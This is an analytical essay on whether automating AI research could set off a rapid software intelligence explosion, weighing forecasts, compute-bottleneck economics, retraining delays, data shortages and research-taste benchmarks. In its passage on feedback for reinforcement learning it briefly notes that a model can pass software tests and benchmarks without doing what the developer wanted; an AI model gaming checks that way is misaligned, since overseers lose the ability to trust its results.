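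For most of 2026, the AI Futures Project thought that events were moving more slowly than in its AI 2027 scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026), and by July they had raised this to 75 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). At that point Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

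Less than three months later, the forecasts changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That is five months ahead of the forecast in AI 2027. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

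They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the exponential growth in labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
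| Use a toy model by Davidson that assumes a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |

The first three methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so if recent trends continue, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 or 2028 even without runaway feedback. The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on data about one company, Anthropic, and the acceleration there is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

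The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. A model that gave the observed speedup less than a 4 percent chance is probably flawed, and keeping only the few runs that match doesn't fix it. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the forecast moved later.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are reading too much into METR's findings, which are evidence that AI is automating AI research but don't show that a superhuman AI researcher would soon become superhuman at everything else. That could require data from other fields, which may be slow to collect. Tadepalli also thinks that growth in experiment compute probably explains some of the acceleration. The objection about other fields applies mainly to the forecast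 that AI will outperform experts at virtually all tasks, and does less to undermine the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher, which is the one that matters for the software loop.

Cotra likewise says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

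### The premises that carry the weight

Full automation matters because if people still do even a small share of the research, most of a huge AI workforce can go unused. If people have to do 5 percent of the research, the total work done can increase at most 20-fold. With labor and compute equally important, software progress is then at most 4.5 times as fast, compared with about 15 times in Forethought's calculation for full automation. Better AI doesn't raise this limit until it can take over the remaining 5 percent. That work could require research judgment or experience running very large training projects.

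The second premise is that research labor can substitute well for experiment compute. If it can't, even full automation gives only a modest speedup, and later improvements can't raise that limit unless they also let researchers learn more from each chip. The premise affects both the initial speedup and everything after it, so much of the disagreement about the next few years is about whether it holds. The economic loop depends on it less, because the supply of chips grows in that loop.

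The third is that the return to research stays above one for long enough. A return below one rules out a software intelligence explosion, though the first jump alone can still produce several years of progress in a single year. For an explosion, the return has to stay above one while software improves by far more than anyone has yet observed, and past data can't show whether it will.

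## Whether computing power for experiments limits the speedup

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can replace another. Researchers at Epoch AI have used it to argue that scarce compute would soon stop a software intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson explains the formula and disputes their conclusion in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

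### The formula and its cap

Economists call the formula a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labor, each measured relative to a present level of 1. The weight α (alpha) is the present elasticity of Y with respect to compute, and 1 − α is the elasticity with respect to labor. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) is 1 if labor can fully replace compute, and lower values mean that labor is a poorer substitute.

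The formula is undefined at ρ = 0, but as ρ approaches zero, the result tends to K^α × L^(1 − α). Greenblatt and Forethought use this constant-elasticity rule, which has no cap.

When ρ is negative, the cap is the pace that research approaches as labor grows without limit and compute stays at 1. L^ρ shrinks as L grows. At ρ = −1, for example, it is 1/10 for ten times the labor and 1/1,000 for a thousand times. The labor term therefore approaches zero, which leaves a cap of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights on labor and compute, α is 0.5, so at ρ = −0.2 the cap is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the present pace. It is 4 times at ρ = −0.5 and 2 times at ρ = −1.

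The 100-day research project is a special case in which ρ is −1 and α is 0.4, the share of the time spent waiting for training runs. These values give the same speedup of about 2.2 when researchers work ten times as fast, and the same cap of 2.5.

With ten times the labor and ρ = −0.5, L^ρ is about 0.32. The average of 1 and 0.32 is 0.66, so the speedup is 0.66^(−2), or about 2.3. The table gives the speedups for other cases, all with equal weights and no extra compute.

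| ρ | 2 times the labor | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No cap |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Ten times the labor makes progress 3.2 times as fast if there is no cap, and 1.8 times as fast if the cap is 2. A moderate speedup is therefore very weak evidence of how large the speedup could become. If software progress were 2.3 times as fast as before, that could mean ten times the labor with a cap of 4, or about five times the labor with no cap. Estimates of labor uplift are far too imprecise to distinguish five times the labor from ten.

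A larger speedup would be more informative. If Anthropic's overall progress has doubled in speed while its training compute kept growing at the old rate, its software progress has become roughly three times as fast. With fixed experiment compute and equal weights, a threefold speedup in software progress is impossible at ρ = −1 and would require about 42 times the labor at ρ = −0.5. But METR's range for the overall speedup starts at 1.3 times, which is possible even under the lowest cap in the table. Anthropic was also adding chips, and more experiment compute raises the cap.

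The choice of ρ matters much more after full automation. Forethought's 15-fold speedup depends on setting ρ to zero. At −0.2, the same labor would make software progress about 7.5 times as fast, and at −0.4, about 4.3 times as fast, which is too slow to fit three years of AI progress into one.

The cap is very sensitive to the weights, and equal weights are only a convenient assumption. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money efficiently, the elasticity of each input equals its share of spending. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, the cap falls from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2, and from 4 to 2.25 at ρ = −0.5. Two-thirds is a rough figure, because the estimate dates from 2024 and companies in a race may not spend efficiently. Still, a value of ρ close to zero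 does not by itself show that the cap is high.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of how well labor and compute can substitute for each other in AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, with one observation per company per year and 27 in total.

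Their method relies on prices. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily replace people with computing power will buy much more compute per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this response. If compute becomes one percent cheaper relative to wages, the company uses σ percent more compute per researcher. σ is related to ρ by the formula σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a σ of one corresponds to a ρ of zero, and any σ below one means there is a cap.

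Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. In the compute version, research depends on the total amount of experiment compute. This gave a σ of 2.58, so halving the relative price of compute would lead a company to use six times as much of it per researcher. In the frontier version, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run. Here the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more near-frontier experiments.

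With equal weights, ten times the labor would make progress about 4.6 times as fast under the compute version but no faster under the frontier version.

The versions disagree because the price of compute and the price of a near-frontier experiment moved in opposite directions. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment of fixed size costs half as much, but one that uses one percent of the largest run's compute costs five times as much. In the compute version, companies bought much more of something as it got cheaper, whereas in the frontier version they kept buying something as it got more expensive, as if they had no substitute.

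Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different data and assumptions.

| Data or method | Compute version | Frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The frontier version always gives an estimate near or below zero. The compute version is less stable. If compute prices are calculated differently, its estimate drops slightly below one, which technically implies a cap. But the cap would be more than 300 times the present pace at equal weights, and the estimate can't be distinguished from one with these data.

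Weaknesses in the data affect the frontier version most. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, even though the frontier version is about how companies trade such experiments against labor. They acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong. Their staff figures also include people who don't do research, and their model treats all researchers as equally skilled.

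There is also some evidence against the compute version. If it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its estimate, but the estimate fell from well above one to about zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later paper by nine economists including Whitfill and Wu, describes the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive.

The answer depends on whether researchers must run experiments near frontier scale. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed ability to learn from small runs would not change Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ. Computing power would become less of a bottleneck if AI steadily improved that ability, but data from before 2025 can't show whether it will.

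More recent work has not resolved this question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence mixed. Their coauthors include Davidson, Jack Clark, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist. They say the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but that it is unclear whether experiments scale this way. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) covers only how AI labor replaces human labor and leaves experiment compute to future research.

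### Gains that appear only at large scale

Past algorithmic progress offers some evidence on whether small experiments are enough. By one widely used estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from. They removed modern features from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most features made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient, and they estimate that other innovations added less than another factor of 10, which puts the total gain at small scale below 100-fold.

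Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes to see whether the benefits grew with scale. For most features they did not. The exception was the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending this trend to the scale of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain in efficiency from the switch to the Transformer. Rebalancing model size and the amount of training data, which also helps more at larger scales, adds another 3.7-fold gain. Together these two changes made training about 1,300 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, so the other changes in that total contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

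These are long extrapolations, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and leading models have many thousands of times more. The total also falls well short of 22,000. But the difference between small and large scales is so big that sizable errors probably wouldn't erase it.

If a method's benefits grow with scale, a small test can make a major advance look minor, which supports the view that researchers need large experiments. Yet Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer's growing advantage using only tiny models, by comparing several sizes. However, they already knew which design had won, and a researcher choosing among hundreds of untested ideas would find it harder to spot such an advantage.

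Small experiments can mislead developers about what works at larger scales, as research on balancing model size and data shows. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI ran small experiments and concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to make models larger. Researchers at DeepMind corrected this in 2022, finding that model size and data should grow together. Later studies traced the mistake partly to the small size of the original experiments. Even so, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the wrong rule would have reduced efficiency by less than a factor of four at the scale of 2023, so small experiments can be useful even when their conclusions are partly wrong.

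A company might also discover an excellent algorithm but lack the training compute to benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality, but quality above the level of compute is wasted. With 100 units of compute, raising quality from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Automated researchers could then find much better algorithms while the company's AI models stopped improving.

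Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less discouraging explanation. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning ever larger training runs and had little reason to look for anything else. If their compute stopped growing, they could look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. The past would then be a poor guide to what automated researchers could achieve on fixed hardware. But progress has so far been much slower at small scale, at about 1.5-fold a year compared with 2.5-fold at the frontier, according to rates that Cunningham and colleagues take from Gundlach's work. Over ten years, those rates compound to gains of about 58-fold and 9,500-fold.

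### Davidson's reply

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that scarce compute would stop an intelligence explosion, but they had no good estimate of ρ for AI research. They used a figure from American manufacturing as an example, which implies a ρ of about −0.4 and a cap of just under 6. Davidson reports that estimates from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the cap between about 2 and 100. He replies, in a Forethought note he describes as rough, that AI research should be less constrained than a factory.

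The factory estimates often come from data in which the amount of labor per machine varied by a factor of only about two. Applying them to automated research means extrapolating to hundreds or thousands of times the labor. In the table of speedups, doubling the labor makes progress between 1.33 and 1.41 times as fast for every value of ρ, so a small error in the data could make the difference between a cap of 2 and no cap at all. Davidson is right that these estimates can't establish a low cap, but for the same reason they can't rule one out.

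The problem also affects the cheapest test that Cunningham and colleagues propose, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No manager could reliably tell a speedup of 1.33 from one of 1.41. A more expensive proposal is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labor. If some teams got a hundred times the usual labor, progress would be 10 times as fast at ρ = 0 but only twice as fast at ρ = −1, a difference that would be easy to detect.

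Davidson also points out that factory estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that AI progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If they are right, ρ can't be as low as −0.4 with equal weights, because even unlimited labor would then produce less than a sixfold speedup. This is only weak evidence against the lowest caps, because none of the eight has worked at a company where every researcher was that good.

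Better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so better software raises the cap as well as supplying more labor. This is a serious problem for the argument that compute is fixed. But greater efficiency does not help if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because better algorithms make the experiments and the largest runs more powerful at the same rate, leaving the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged.

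Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has been falling for ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year and the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold, the number of these experiments falls by almost four-fifths in five years. If they were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it seems to have continued.

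This is the best evidence in the reply, but it has weaknesses. The leading companies may have gained a larger share of the world's chips, which would have given them more computing power for experiments than the global figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that much of the measured progress occurred because growing compute made old discoveries more valuable. The rate of new discoveries could then have slowed unnoticed.

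Another objection is that AI can improve in several ways, and only one of them has to work. Besides choosing experiments better, automated researchers could build better software around a model or have models generate their own training data. Some gains don't require large training runs. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously made several improvements that get more output from the same hardware. But gains of this kind run out, so the objection is stronger early in an acceleration than later.

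Davidson adds that over long periods, businesses adapt to shortages by finding ways of working that use more of whatever is plentiful, and estimates of ρ move closer to zero. This can take decades, but Davidson thinks that fast AI systems might reorganize research in days or weeks. They could certainly rewrite software that quickly, but they would still need experiments to find out whether a new way of doing research works, so the reorganization itself could run into the bottleneck.

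Davidson's estimate that ρ is between −0.2 and 0 rests mostly on a judgment about the cap. After considering what unlimited labor could do and talking with AI researchers, Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. However, Forethought's own interviews with researchers suggested that compute would probably remain a bottleneck. Davidson admits that a skeptic could accept a low cap.

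Even at ρ = −0.2, limited compute would do little to slow the early stages of an acceleration, though it might stop it later. Davidson gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. Even a much smaller acceleration would be far from gradual. With equal weights, compute alone would hold software progress to three times its present pace if ρ were about −0.63. That value is well below Davidson's range but within the range of estimates for the wider economy.

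### The supply of chips

Companies already use most of their research chips for something other than training the models they release. The 10 percent figure for OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 comes from Epoch AI, which estimated the cost of the final run for each model that OpenAI released or announced over about a year. These runs cost about $500 million in total, out of $5 billion spent on compute for research and development. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released, so the share for experiments alone is unknown but below 90 percent. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on running its models. The spending figures come from documents for investors and include projections for the last months of the year.

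Two Chinese companies much smaller than OpenAI show the same pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) examined the spending that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public. Final training runs accounted for about 23 percent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai.

A company can't free up many chips for experiments by training fewer models. If OpenAI had skipped every final training run in 2024, it would have had about 11 percent more compute for the rest of its research. Even if it had also stopped serving customers, it would have had only about 50 percent more.

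Buying or renting more chips makes a much bigger difference. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. These figures include spending on chips used to serve customers, so they don't show how fast experiment compute is growing.

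The cap in the formula is proportional to experiment compute. If experiment compute tripled in a year, a cap of 4 today could become 12, though part of the increase would only make up for new ideas getting harder to find. So even if a lack of compute would stop a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, progress need not stay slow while companies keep building data centers.

Growth in compute may slow. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI's data centers reach 12 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2027, their growth will have slowed from threefold to 2.5-fold a year, which is still very fast. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's success in expanding its infrastructure that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop this growth.

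The number of near-frontier experiments can also rise if companies stop making their training runs larger. OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. With more compute for research and a smaller final run, OpenAI could run more experiments close to the size of that run. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more training compute again, so this may have been temporary.

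### Agents and experiments on the same chips

The formula treats labor and compute as separate inputs, but agents and experiments run on the same chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold, so that share can't have been more than 1 percent before the rise. It also reports that the company's agents processed about 22 times as much text as before, and cautions that neither number measures research progress.

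Suppose agents do all of a company's research on 1 percent of its chips, and experiments use the other 99 percent. An even split would give the company 50 times the labor but only about half the experiments. With equal weights, progress would be about 5 times as fast at ρ = 0, 3 times as fast at −0.2 and 1.7 times as fast at −0.5. At ρ = −1 it would be no faster, because the loss of experiments would cancel out the gain from labor. In that case, the company would do best to give agents about 9 percent of the chips, which would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

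The share of chips that a company gives to agents therefore suggests how scarce it believes experiments are. If OpenAI devoted half of its research compute to agents, it would presumably have found that labor replaces experiments fairly well. A share that leveled off below 10 percent would suggest the opposite. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, agents that started with 1 percent of the company's compute would need all of it within eight months, even if total compute tripled every year. The growth has to slow soon, and the level at which it does would be evidence of how well labor replaces experiments.

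The benefits of running more agents may also diminish quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars spent on agents and experiments, while human researchers kept finding more as spending rose. The result comes from a single run on one task, and better models may keep finding improvements for longer. If the pattern holds more widely, companies will have less reason to take chips away from experiments to run more agents, and a lack of good ideas to test will explain part of the apparent compute shortage.

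## Training time, data and research judgment

Even with plenty of chips, AI research has other bottlenecks. A company has to finish training a model before that model can help build the next one. It also needs training data for the right skills, and someone has to judge which ideas are worth testing. Better AI could ease each of these, but perhaps not fast enough to keep progress accelerating.

### Training time

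A training run mostly uses the methods that exist when it starts. This matters little while methods improve slowly. But if AI researchers doubled the efficiency of training every month, a 100-day run would produce a model built with methods a tenth as efficient as the newest ones available when it finished.

In a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson examined whether this delay would stop a software intelligence explosion. Davidson starts with an estimate that leaves out retraining. Once AI has automated all AI research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Five doublings correspond to a return to research of 1.25, which means each doubling takes 87 percent as long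 as the one before.

With retraining, the company must also halve the length of its training runs to double the overall pace. It can do so by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a more capable model with the same compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency rather than five. If the first doubling takes a month, an endless series of doublings would take about 9.2 months with retraining and 7.7 months without it. Progress still accelerates, and retraining adds only about 20 percent to the total time.

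The delay is larger in more extreme scenarios. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining means the pace doubles only after two software doublings, and the same series takes 3.4 months instead of 2.

Davidson also built a simple simulation, which produced much longer delays. It begins when an AI system that can do all AI research has just finished training, and software is improving about ten times as fast as it was in early 2025. In one version, the company puts all its training compute into research and can use each new algorithm immediately. In the other, it splits that compute equally between research and continually retraining the AI. The table shows how many months pass before capabilities become infinite. Real capabilities would reach some limit first, so these figures are useful mainly for comparison.

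| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, after a 100-day first run | Retraining, after a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining roughly triples the time after a 100-day run and doubles it after a 30-day run. The 20 percent estimate is much lower because it assumes that the company has been shortening its runs as software progress sped up, whereas in the simulation full automation arrives while runs are still long. Training time is therefore a bigger obstacle if full automation comes suddenly than if companies approach it gradually. Even with the longest delay in the table, the explosion ends little more than two years after full automation.

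The simulation may understate the delay because it lets the company keep training its existing model. Some new methods, such as a different architecture, could require training a new model from scratch.

Shorter training runs also produce less capable models. A company that cuts a run from 90 days to 30 on the same chips trains with a third of the compute. At an estimated 4.5 ECI points per doubling of effective compute, the model would score about 7 points lower, or seven times the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Better methods, improving at the published rates of 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year, would make up the loss in about six to eleven months.

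The sacrifice is worthwhile only if methods are improving fast enough. Suppose a company wants the best possible model in 100 days. It can train for all 100 days, or spend 70 days improving its methods and train for 30. If efficiency doubles every six months, the wait makes the methods 1.3 times as efficient, and the short run has 39 percent as much effective compute as the long one. If efficiency doubles every month, the methods become five times as efficient, and the short run has about 50 percent more effective compute than the long one. Companies would therefore have a reason to shorten their runs as research sped up, which supports Davidson's lower estimate.

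Training runs can only get so short. Each of the many small adjustments in training builds on the last, so a method that needs less computation but just as many adjustments might save chips without saving much time. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies can't spread the work across enough chips at once. Testing and safety reviews add time that more efficient training doesn't reduce.

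In March 2025, Davidson estimated that a leading training run took about three months and that the gap between leading models was one to two years. Companies now release models much more often. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and, by November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra. Full training runs may not have become shorter, though, because a company can also release a new version after training an existing model further.

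Better instructions, better tools and cheaper ways to run a model can all make existing AI researchers more productive without retraining. In *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI plans experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) changed the software around Claude Opus 5.0 so that the model had to keep thinking between experiments. It then needed about 28 percent less experiment compute to reach the same results, equivalent to about 1.4 months of progress in new models, though the uncertainty range includes no gain. In earlier trials, a small change that let the model reuse its processing of previous text cut the cost of running the research agent about fivefold without affecting its performance.

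Davidson left such gains out of the calculations. Without them, three-month training runs make an intelligence explosion in under ten months unlikely, but large gains might allow one. These gains probably can't continue indefinitely, because they mostly make better use of what a model has already learned.

### Data

Companies train a language model on an enormous amount of text and then on more specialized material, such as expert demonstrations and reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A company may need more data of the kind it already has, better examples of a skill, or examples of a skill that its data don't cover. For example, it might have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built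 them.

Shortages of suitable training data could delay the full automation of AI research. Forethought believes that limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce the benefit of training on more text. The internet has plenty of code but few records of how a good researcher decides what to try next. So far, practice on some research tasks seems to make models only slightly better at others. Companies might therefore have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most of the tasks in AI research, which are complex and varied. If practice carried over much better, a modest number of environments could be enough.

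Forethought is much less worried about data once full automation has arrived. It mainly replies that software progress means reaching the same capability with less compute and data, so such progress does not depend on a growing supply of text. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that supports this view, in which Anson Ho and others found that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as giving a model more data.

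But a new method could halve the computation in a training run without reducing the amount of text the model needs. Forethought itself says it is unclear how much less data language models now need to learn the same things. The historical gains in efficiency are therefore weaker evidence about data than about compute.

Data quality may also become harder to improve. Until now, companies have improved it largely by drawing on what people already know. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and the startup Mechanize turns real software into difficult practice environments. Once AI surpasses the best human experts, it can no longer learn better methods by copying them. It has to produce better examples than any that exist, which takes thought and computing power.

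Reinforcement learning is one way past this limit, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Models can also work on a problem for a long time and then learn to produce the improved answer quickly. Forethought points to 2025 as evidence that new techniques can make up for scarce data. A shortage of good internet text could have slowed progress that year, but reinforcement learning helped keep up the overall pace. People could still supply problems and check many of the answers at that point, so this is only partial evidence about what AI could do after surpassing people.

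New techniques bring a further difficulty, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer well because they have learned from millions of human-written explanations of it and programs that use it. If AI invented a replacement, there would be no such material to learn from. An AI system might therefore match human researchers on familiar methods but fall behind them on its own inventions. A few papers about the new method wouldn't be enough, because models need many more examples than people do. AI could write the missing tutorials and programs, but models often learn less from AI-written data than from human-written data, and purely AI-written data often works worse than a mixture of the two.

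Forethought expects these problems to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping progress from accelerating, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. It argues that data shortages will make every step harder by about the same proportion. In the earlier example, where each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, the endless series takes 8 months. If data problems make every doubling take 50 percent longer, the series takes 12 months, but each doubling still takes less time than the one before.

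This works only if the burden stays roughly constant. If, for example, each new generation of AI has to construct more of its own data, so that the extra work grows by half with every doubling, each doubling takes about 12 percent longer than the last (0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125) and progress slows. In this example, acceleration ends if the burden grows by more than a third at each step. Forethought gives reasons to think the burden would be stable, but nobody has been able to measure it beyond the level of human experts.

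Automating work outside AI research would require separate data. Forethought expects automated researchers to discover learning methods that need no more examples than a person does. Learning methods often carry over across fields even when trained models do not. A model trained to play chess is no good at Go, but the learning method behind AlphaZero can master both games. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share these recordings because their private knowledge protects them from competitors. Forethought thinks that high prices or exclusive agreements would persuade most of them, and that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. This is the most speculative part of its argument, since it depends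 on both a learning method that doesn't exist yet and the cooperation of many businesses.

### Choosing what to test

AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training reinforces whatever produced the successful ones, so developers need a quick way to identify them. A program that checks every step of a mathematical proof gives almost perfect feedback. Software tests and benchmark scores are less reliable, because a model can pass them without doing what the developer wanted. Human and AI judges are more fallible still, and a model's assessment of its own work is the least reliable, because the model may repeat the mistake it made in doing the work. Even perfect feedback on results doesn't show which research questions are worth asking.

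Researchers call the ability to choose good questions and experiments "research taste". *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one part of it by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. An Anthropic model wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal about 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, they agreed 68 percent of the time, counting only the cases in which they felt strongly confident.

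The final test contains 92 pairs in which one proposal scored at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and most other models did about as well as guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

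With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More fundamentally, nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts and not whether the experts were right.

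The much larger *IdeaTaste* (2026) also compares models with people. It covers more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals in four areas of computer science and measures how closely they resemble the work that human researchers later did. The models fell well short of matching that work. They were better at finding the general directions that interested a field than at turning those directions into the specific approaches that researchers pursued. This suggests a weakness in the practical part of research planning, although a proposal that differs from human work isn't necessarily worse.

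Jaffe and Sherburn reached a more favorable conclusion about AI by measuring results. They gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems, including choosing training data and making models resist hostile instructions. The models and experts planned experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

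The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much experiment compute as the experts to reach the same results, which gave it a score of 2.3 (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average with the model and $9,123 with an expert. The leading models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

If the result held for real AI research, better judgment would ease the shortage of experiment compute. A company whose researchers learned 2.3 times as much from each hour of experiments would benefit roughly as if its chips were 2.3 times as fast. In the standard economic formula, that would raise a cap of 4 times the present pace to about 9 times.

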